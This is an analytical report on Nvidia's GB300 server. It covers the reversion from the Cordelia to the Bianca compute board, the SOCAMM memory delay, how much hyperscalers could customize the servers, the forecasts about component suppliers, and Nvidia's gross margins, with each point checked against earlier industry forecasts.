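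In April, Nvidia told its partners that it was going back to Bianca, according to two suppliers who spoke to the Financial Times (cited in TweakTown's *NVIDIA suppliers solve AI rack issues*, 2025). Investors seem to have heard about it the same month. *NVIDIA's Recent Switch To The Bianca Compute Board From Cordelia* (Saleem, 2025) reported that the investment bank KeyBanc welcomed the switch, and it treats Nvidia's mid-April announcement of a charge on its China chips as recent news.

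Nvidia reportedly told the memory makers Samsung, SK hynix and Micron on 14 May that SOCAMM would be delayed. TechPowerUp's *NVIDIA Reportedly Postpones SOCAMM Rollout* (T0@st, 2025) summarizes a ZDNet Korea report on the delay, according to which SOCAMM is now likely to arrive with the Rubin generation. The Financial Times published its own account on 27 May.

On Nvidia's earnings call the next day, finance chief Colette Kress said the GB300 would have the "same electrical and mechanical specifications as GB200". She called it a "drop-in design" that would let cloud companies keep the systems and manufacturing they already used for the GB200. Nvidia had begun sending samples to the largest of these companies earlier that month. By July the first GB300 racks were being delivered, and Tu and Chen (2025) reported in *With GB300 on track and no Cordelia detours* that the product was on schedule.

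The statement that nothing had changed since Christmas was true of the boards displayed in March but was out of date within about six weeks.

### Who gave which reason

Kress did not mention Cordelia or say why Nvidia had chosen the older layout. The explanations all come from other people, most of them unnamed:

| Reported cause | Who gave it |
|---|---|
| Problems installing the parts | two suppliers, to the Financial Times |
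| Signal loss at the GPU socket | KeyBanc, as its own belief |
| Data loss on the Cordelia board | ZDNet Korea |
| Heat in the SOCAMM modules | ZDNet Korea |
| Low yields in Blackwell design and packaging | ZDNet Korea |

The first three problems could easily be one, since a badly seated module gives a weak signal, which corrupts data. This is an inference, and no engineer has publicly described the fault in enough detail to confirm it. The yield problem is a weaker explanation, because the B300 needed the same difficult packaging on either board.

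Nvidia was also short of time. Tom's Hardware's *Nvidia GB200 production ramps up after suppliers tackle AI server overheating* (2025), citing the Financial Times, reports that the first GB200 racks overheated, leaked coolant and lost connections between chips, and that suppliers spent months fixing them. A SemiAnalysis analyst told the newspaper that Nvidia had not given its partners enough time to prepare, according to The Asia Business Daily's *Nvidia Resolves Technical Issues with Blackwell Rack, Ramps Up Shipments* (2025). A second new board within a year would have risked similar problems. KeyBanc thought that returning to Bianca would let Nvidia keep its launch date, and Tom's Hardware's *Large-scale shipments of Nvidia GB300 servers tipped to start in September* (2025) notes that reusing the design spared manufacturers a complete redesign. On that schedule, even a moderate fault in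 the sockets may have been enough to make Nvidia abandon them.

Going back to the Bianca board would have ruled the memory modules out of the GB300, since Bianca has soldered memory. But the modules also seem to have had technical problems. TrendForce later relayed a report in the Korean newspaper etnews that such problems had halted the first version of SOCAMM twice, and that Nvidia then scrapped it in favor of a second version, SOCAMM2.

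### The board that shipped

Lenovo's parts list shows that each tray in the finished GB300 rack holds two boards with the Bianca layout. The CPU is soldered, so replacing it means replacing the whole board.

Lenovo's guide loosely refers to the GPUs as "SXM7" and the memory as "modules", which could suggest that both are removable. But it also gives the GPU a power limit of 1,100 watts, which belongs to the eight-GPU HGX version, so Lenovo probably copied some of the GPU description from there. The memory is in a "fixed configuration" despite being called "modules".

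Other specification pages still describe Cordelia as the GB300. The reseller OpenZeka has a copy of Nvidia's preliminary text, in which the GB300 "superchip" has four GPUs and two CPUs and the rack has up to 18 TB of "SOCAMM with LPDDR5X". Nvidia's current product page is nearly identical, but it omits the paragraph about the four-GPU superchip and lists 17 TB of plain LPDDR5X. These two versions are the best public evidence from Nvidia that the design changed.

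A reference page by Glenn Lockwood also lists a single board, in a fully liquid-cooled server, on which the CPUs, GPUs and network chips are all "individually replaceable". This description matches the board he photographed at GTC. Lenovo's tray, by contrast, has eight fans, and its network chips are on separate cards.

### Axiado or Aspeed?

A server has small controllers that stay on when the main processors are off, so that an operator can check temperatures, update software or restart the machine remotely. The baseboard management controller (BMC) manages the whole server, and in Nvidia's systems a second controller, the HMC, manages the board with the GPUs. The December forecast concerned only the HMC, which was to come from Axiado, an American startup, instead of Aspeed, the Taiwanese company that supplied it for the GB200.

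Lenovo's tray still uses an Aspeed chip, the AST2600, as its BMC. The HMC is a separate card with an Nvidia part number, and Lenovo does not name the maker of the chip on it. The forecast therefore remains unconfirmed, and there are reasons to doubt it. Axiado said its newer controller, the AX3080, would not enter production until the fourth quarter of 2025, but GB300 racks were shipping by July. At the Computex trade show in May, Aspeed expected each GB300 rack to have about 71 management controllers, similar to the GB200, the Taipei Times (2025) reported. Losing one HMC per tray would have reduced Aspeed's share of these by 18, although the 71 may include other companies' chips.

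Axiado hardware did get into some Nvidia-based servers. Electronics Media's *Axiado and Inventec Showcase AI-Driven Platform Security and Autonomous System Management* (2025) describes an Axiado card in servers that the manufacturer Inventec built around the GB200. According to the December report, Aspeed was the supplier for that generation.

### What survived

One GB300 product, a desktop workstation with one CPU and one GPU, may still use the removable memory. ServeTheHome saw SOCAMM on the workstation's motherboard in March 2025, and a year later Supermicro (2026) announced that its version was generally available. Wccftech's *NVIDIA DGX Station Upgraded With GB300 Blackwell Ultra Desktop Superchip* lists 496 GB of LPDDR5X for the workstation. That is closer to the 500 GB per CPU in the abandoned rack specification than to the 480 GB on the soldered boards, but the difference is weak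 evidence that the memory is removable, and the listing does not specify whether it is.

Removable memory has arrived in the Rubin generation. Rubin's compute board, Strata, pairs the GPUs with Vera, a new Nvidia CPU. A picture in The Korea Times' *GTC 2026 to become stage for low-power memory competition* (2026) shows Samsung's SOCAMM2 modules above and below the Vera CPU in a system that Nvidia presented on CNBC in February 2026. TrendForce notes that these modules can be replaced and upgraded, unlike soldered memory.

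It is less clear whether Rubin's GPUs are removable. According to the Financial Times, Nvidia told suppliers in 2025 that Cordelia would return with Rubin, but plans for sockets had already changed once. Removable memory doesn't prove that the GPUs are removable, because they can still be soldered to the board.

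## Did cloud companies gain the freedom to design their own servers?

Cloud companies could change more of the GB300 than of the GB200, but much less than Patel and colleagues expected. They designed many of their own parts for the front half of the server tray, while Nvidia kept control of the main board in the back half. Patel and colleagues expected Amazon to gain the most, but Amazon used Nvidia's network cards in many of its racks.

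### What customers lost with the GB200

Hyperscalers employ thousands of people to cut the cost of their servers, and these teams normally choose or design everything from processors to screws. With the GB200, Nvidia allowed them few changes inside the server, because it was in a hurry to bring the product to market and the rack needed new kinds of power supply and cooling.

Cloud companies lost the most freedom in their choice of network cards. These cards connect a GPU server to a back-end network, which carries traffic between GPUs in different racks, and a front-end network, which links the server to storage and the internet. According to the December report, Meta had hoped to buy cards from both Broadcom and Nvidia but settled for Nvidia alone, and Google gave up its in-house card.

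Customers still had some choices. In *GB200 Hardware Architecture*, Patel, Chu and Tseng (2024) wrote that Amazon, Google and Microsoft would keep their own front-end cards. They also expected Meta to use a special board called Ariel in some racks, with one GPU per CPU instead of two, because its recommendation systems need a lot of CPU memory. Customers therefore lost choice mostly on the back-end side.

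### How a network card put Amazon in smaller racks

Amazon was the only large customer that insisted on its own back-end network card, the Elastic Fabric Adapter (EFA). On the standard Bianca board, Nvidia's ConnectX cards sit under the same water-cooled plate as the GPUs and CPU. They also contain a PCIe switch, which passes data between the card and the processors. To use its own cards, Amazon had to put them at the front of the tray, run cables to them and add separate PCIe switches.

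Nvidia's cooling plate didn't reach any of these parts, so they needed air cooling. The trays in an NVL72 are one rack unit high (about 4.5 cm), which doesn't leave enough room for the airflow. Amazon therefore had to use trays twice as high, and a rack of those has 36 GPUs.

Two such racks can be joined so that all 72 GPUs still work as one machine. But the pair needs 36 NVLink switch chips instead of 18, plus 162 expensive cables between the racks, and it draws about 10 kW more power, or 140 watts per GPU. Patel and colleagues estimated that the copper connections for NVLink cost more than twice as much as in an NVL72. They expected little loss of speed from sending data between the racks through two switches instead of one, with no noticeable effect on training or for most users.

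In July 2024, SemiAnalysis thought most buyers would choose paired racks because few data centers could power and cool a single 120 kW rack. By December, it listed Meta, Google, Microsoft, Oracle, xAI and CoreWeave as deploying the single-rack NVL72, with Amazon as the exception.

The GB300 was supposed to solve Amazon's problem. In the December report, SemiAnalysis expected Amazon to design its own main board, with water cooling for the PCIe switches, and to have a new 400 Gb/s network card in mass production in the third quarter of 2025. Amazon could then return to the NVL72 and keep its own network.

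### What they could change in the GB300

The best account of what happened is also from SemiAnalysis. In February 2026, Chu and colleagues wrote that the front half of the GB300 tray was highly customizable and differed greatly between hyperscalers. Nvidia's standard design has four ConnectX-8 cards for the back-end network and one BlueField-3, a more elaborate card with its own processor, for the front-end network. Most hyperscalers replaced the BlueField with their own card. They also changed the power modules, local storage and management module.

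Nvidia describes this freedom more modestly. Wccftech's *NVIDIA Dives Into Technical Details of Its Blackwell GB200 & GB300* reports on a talk in which the company described "small customizations" to parts such as the management module and network card. Some of this freedom wasn't new, since three hyperscalers had already planned to use their own front-end cards in the GB200.

After Nvidia went back to Bianca, the GPUs, the CPU and their memory again came on one finished board, so cloud companies did not get a custom main board.

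Chu and colleagues add that "even Amazon" often uses the ConnectX-8 in its GB300 racks. They don't explain why, but the card avoids each problem Amazon had with the GB200. It fits under the standard cooling plate, has its own PCIe switch and is twice as fast as the 400 Gb/s card Amazon was preparing. If that was the reason, Amazon solved these problems by giving up its own card in those racks rather than designing a board around it.

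There is little public evidence that Meta got its second supplier of network cards, or that Google went back to using its own. But Meta can choose the switches outside the rack. Chu and colleagues expected Meta's Rubin clusters to use switches built around a Broadcom chip.

### What Amazon offered, and when

Amazon's cloud division, Amazon Web Services (AWS), announced the general availability of its GB200 systems on 9 July 2025 in *Amazon P6e-GB200 UltraServers now available for the highest GPU performance in EC2* (2025). AWS's *New Amazon EC2 P6e-GB200 UltraServers accelerated by NVIDIA Grace Blackwell GPUs* lists two sizes, with 36 and 72 GPUs. These sizes would fit SemiAnalysis's description of 36-GPU racks joined in pairs, but AWS could also be renting out half of a 72-GPU rack.

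The larger size has 28.8 terabits per second of EFA bandwidth, or 400 Gb/s per GPU. SemiAnalysis gave the speed of Amazon's GB200 card as 400 Gb/s in July 2024 but 200 Gb/s in December. AWS's technical manual, *Maximize network bandwidth on Amazon EC2 instances with multiple network cards*, may explain the difference. Each GPU has two physical cards that can carry 400 Gb/s each, but the GPU is limited to 400 Gb/s in total, so each card carries 200 Gb/s when both are in use. AWS doesn't say whether this is the new card from the forecast. If it is, the card arrived in the predicted quarter, but in the GB200.

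AWS followed on 18 November with eight-GPU B300 servers, announced in *Amazon EC2 P6-B300 instances with NVIDIA Blackwell Ultra GPUs are now available* (2025). Each GPU gets 800 Gb/s of bandwidth on EFA, Amazon's own network, from two 400 Gb/s cards, for a total of 6.4 Tb/s per server. The use of EFA is surprising because ServeTheHome's *The NVIDIA HGX B300 NVL16 is Massively Different* had concluded that anyone buying the B300 or GB300 would end up with Nvidia's back-end network, since Nvidia had built its network chips into the design. Amazon evidently found a way around this, possibly by using Nvidia's chips only as PCIe switches that pass data to its own cards.

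The GB300 racks became available on 2 December, according to AWS's *Amazon EC2 P6e-GB300 UltraServers accelerated by NVIDIA GB300 NVL72* (2025). AWS's product page, *Amazon EC2 P6e UltraServers and P6 instances*, lists close to 20 TB of GPU memory per rack, which matches 72 GPUs with 279 GB each. It describes EFA as the network for the whole family but gives a bandwidth only for the GB200 version. The ConnectX-8 racks that Chu and colleagues mention could be ones Amazon built for particular customers or for itself.

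Amazon designed its own cooling equipment, but it didn't need the GB300 to do so. Channel Insider's *AWS Launches Blackwell-Powered Servers for AI at Scale* reports that the GB200 systems were AWS's first large deployment of liquid cooling and used a heat exchanger that AWS had designed. TechRadar quotes Dave Brown, an AWS vice president, as saying that the cooling systems on the market would have taken up too much floor space, required major changes to buildings or used much more water. Amazon says it went from a whiteboard sketch to a prototype in four months and delivered the first production unit 11 months later. All this equipment stands outside the server, so Amazon could design it without Nvidia changing the board.

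### Microsoft was not slow

Patel and colleagues also warned that, with the new freedom, hyperscalers would have to design and test much more themselves. They called the platform the most complicated one hyperscalers had ever worked on, apart from Google's own TPU systems. They expected Microsoft to be among the slowest and to still be buying some GB200s in the fourth quarter.

On 9 October 2025, Microsoft (2025) announced what it called the first large production cluster of GB300s, with "more than 4,600 NVIDIA GB300 NVL72". Buck, in *Microsoft Azure Unveils World’s First NVIDIA GB300 NVL72 Supercomputing Cluster for OpenAI*, gives this figure as the number of GPUs, which would fill about 64 racks, though Microsoft's wording could be read as 4,600 racks.

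| Date in 2025 | Company | What it announced | Back-end network per GPU |
|---|---|---|---|
| 3 July | CoreWeave | first GB300 rack | not given |
| 9 July | AWS | GB200, up to 72 GPUs | 400 Gb/s, Amazon's own |
| 9 October | Microsoft | GB300 cluster, over 4,600 GPUs | 800 Gb/s, Nvidia's |
| 18 November | AWS | eight-GPU B300 servers | 800 Gb/s, Amazon's own |
| 2 December | AWS | GB300, general availability | not given |

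CoreWeave (2025), a smaller company that specializes in renting out GPUs, was three months earlier than Microsoft. But its first installation, on which it worked with Dell, the data center company Switch and the cooling company Vertiv, was small. ServeTheHome's *Dell and CoreWeave Show Off First NVIDIA GB300 NVL72 Rack* describes it as a single rack. Microsoft seems to have been one of the fastest hyperscalers.

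The forecast probably failed because it assumed a new board. With the Bianca board back, Microsoft had much less to design, and it also used Nvidia's InfiniBand network. Microsoft mentions its own heat exchangers and power distribution, but these are outside the server, like Amazon's. Microsoft may still have been buying some GB200s at the end of the year, as the report predicted, since a company can launch a new product while still receiving the old one.

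Amazon's case fits the warning better. In July 2024, Patel and colleagues predicted that the extra engineering for Amazon's own network card would delay its GB200 systems. AWS made those systems generally available six days after CoreWeave announced its first GB300. The cooling project may have caused some of that delay.

Customers switched to the GB300 quickly. In the quarter to 26 October 2025, it overtook the GB200 and brought in about two-thirds of Blackwell revenue, finance chief Colette Kress said on NVIDIA's *Q3 2026 Earnings Call* (2025). This supports the December report's claim that every hyperscaler had decided to buy the GB300 and that many orders would move to it from the third quarter. Patel and colleagues attributed those decisions partly to the customers' wish for more control, but customers could switch quickly partly because so little of the server had changed.

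### Rubin leaves less room

Customers can change less in the Rubin generation, mainly because Nvidia wanted the tray to be easier to build. Cables inside the GB200 and GB300 trays were easy to damage and became a major cause of assembly faults. Rubin's tray has almost no cables. Instead, its modules plug into a circuit board across the middle of the tray, which Nvidia says cuts assembly from two hours to five minutes.

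A customer's own module must have exactly the same shape as Nvidia's so that it lines up with the electrical connector and coolant coupling. Chu and colleagues say customers can still change power delivery, management and the front-end network card. Hyperscalers are redesigning their front-end cards to fit the space of Nvidia's BlueField-4. Local storage, which they could choose freely in the GB300, has moved onto the module that carries Nvidia's back-end cards.

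The new Rubin tray also has no fans, so every custom part inside it needs liquid cooling. In the GB200 and GB300, air does about 15% of the cooling, so customers could install a card without a water-cooled plate. Amazon still has a version, which SemiAnalysis calls a "Nitro Box", with its own network cards, so a large enough customer can apparently get an exception.

### The predicted winners and losers

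If Nvidia had supplied fewer parts, some of its suppliers would have lost business and others would have gained it. The return to Bianca removed the reason to expect most of these changes.

| Company | Forecast in December 2024 | After the return to Bianca |
|---|---|---|
| Wistron | biggest loser among manufacturers, as more companies could make the board | still one of the two main board makers |
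| Foxconn | loses board work, but is the only maker of the GPU module and its socket | no module or socket to make for the GB300 rack, but keeps its board work |
| Micron | main supplier of removable CPU memory | no removable memory in the GB300 rack; the product returns with Rubin |
| Monolithic Power Systems | loses market share in voltage regulators | regulators are back on Nvidia's board; effect on its share unknown |

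Chu and colleagues wrote in 2026 that Wistron and Foxconn were the main board makers for both Blackwell and Rubin. Other manufacturers also got Blackwell work, but they bought finished Bianca boards from Nvidia and built trays around them. For Rubin, only Foxconn, Quanta and Wistron can assemble the trays automatically. Smaller companies have to buy trays from one of these three or assemble them by hand. Wistron was predicted to lose business, but it is now one of three companies with an advantage over the rest.

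The forecast for Micron was right about the kind of product, but it was too early and wrong about the buyer. Nvidia buys Rubin's removable memory itself. Chu and colleagues think this helps customers, because they assume Nvidia pays $6.77 per gigabyte when the market contract price is $10.63. For a rack with the maximum 55 TB, the difference is about $210,000. In December 2024 SemiAnalysis presented direct purchasing as a way for hyperscalers to save money, but when memory is scarce, the largest buyer may get a better price than they can.

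SemiAnalysis told its clients on 25 October 2024 that Monolithic Power Systems, which makes voltage regulators, would lose market share because hyperscalers would choose their own regulators for the GB300. The December report says that the company's stock fell by more than 37% over the following month, "due to the market's realization of the facts in our leading research".

The fall alone is weak evidence for that explanation. The company published quarterly results in the same month, and the report does not compare its shares with those of other chip makers or separate the note's effect from that of other news. SemiAnalysis was also advertising a paid service. Even if the note did move the share price, that would show only that investors believed the forecast. Anyone who sold because they expected hyperscalers to choose their own regulators was relying on a plan that Nvidia dropped about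 six months later. The company could still have lost GB300 business, but only if Nvidia itself had chosen other suppliers.

### Nvidia's gross margin

Gross margin is the share of revenue left after subtracting the cost of making the product. At a 75% margin, Nvidia charges four times what it pays for a part, so a $1,000 component adds $4,000 to the customer's bill. A hyperscaler that could buy the component directly at the same price as Nvidia would save $3,000. This is what the December report meant by taking parts out of Nvidia's "margin stacking".

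The free part of the report predicted that Nvidia's margin would change during 2025, but not whether it would rise or fall. The margin could have risen even as profit per board fell. Suppose Nvidia sells a board for $100,000 that costs $27,000 to make, a margin of 73%. If it stops supplying parts that cost $5,000 and sold for $10,000, its profit falls from $73,000 to $68,000, but its margin rises to 75.6%.

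These are the margins that Nvidia reported for the whole company:

| Quarter to | Gross margin |
|---|---|
| October 2024 | 75.0% |
| April 2025 | 71.3% before a write-down |
| July 2025 | 72.7% |
| October 2025 | 73.6% |

The write-down in April 2025 was a $4.5 billion charge for the H20, a chip for the Chinese market. With the charge included, the margin was about 61%, based on figures in a results statement from NVIDIA (2025). Nvidia later reversed $180 million of the charge, which raised the July margin by about 0.4 points. For the quarter to January 2026, Nvidia forecast a margin of about 75%.

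Nvidia's margin rose as the GB300 took over, but the company does not publish margins for single products. Kress credited the October 2025 increase to the mix of data center products, faster production and lower costs. That mix includes networking, where revenue had grown by 162% in a year. GB200 production had also started badly, so costs would probably have fallen as manufacturers solved its problems, even without a new chip. Kress expected the prices Nvidia pays for supplies to rise the following year.

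The change that was supposed to shift the margin also largely did not happen. Nvidia kept selling the whole GB300 board, including the memory and regulators, and earning its margin on those parts. If the GB300 did raise Nvidia's margin, the cause was more likely its price or production cost than the parts customers were supposed to buy themselves.
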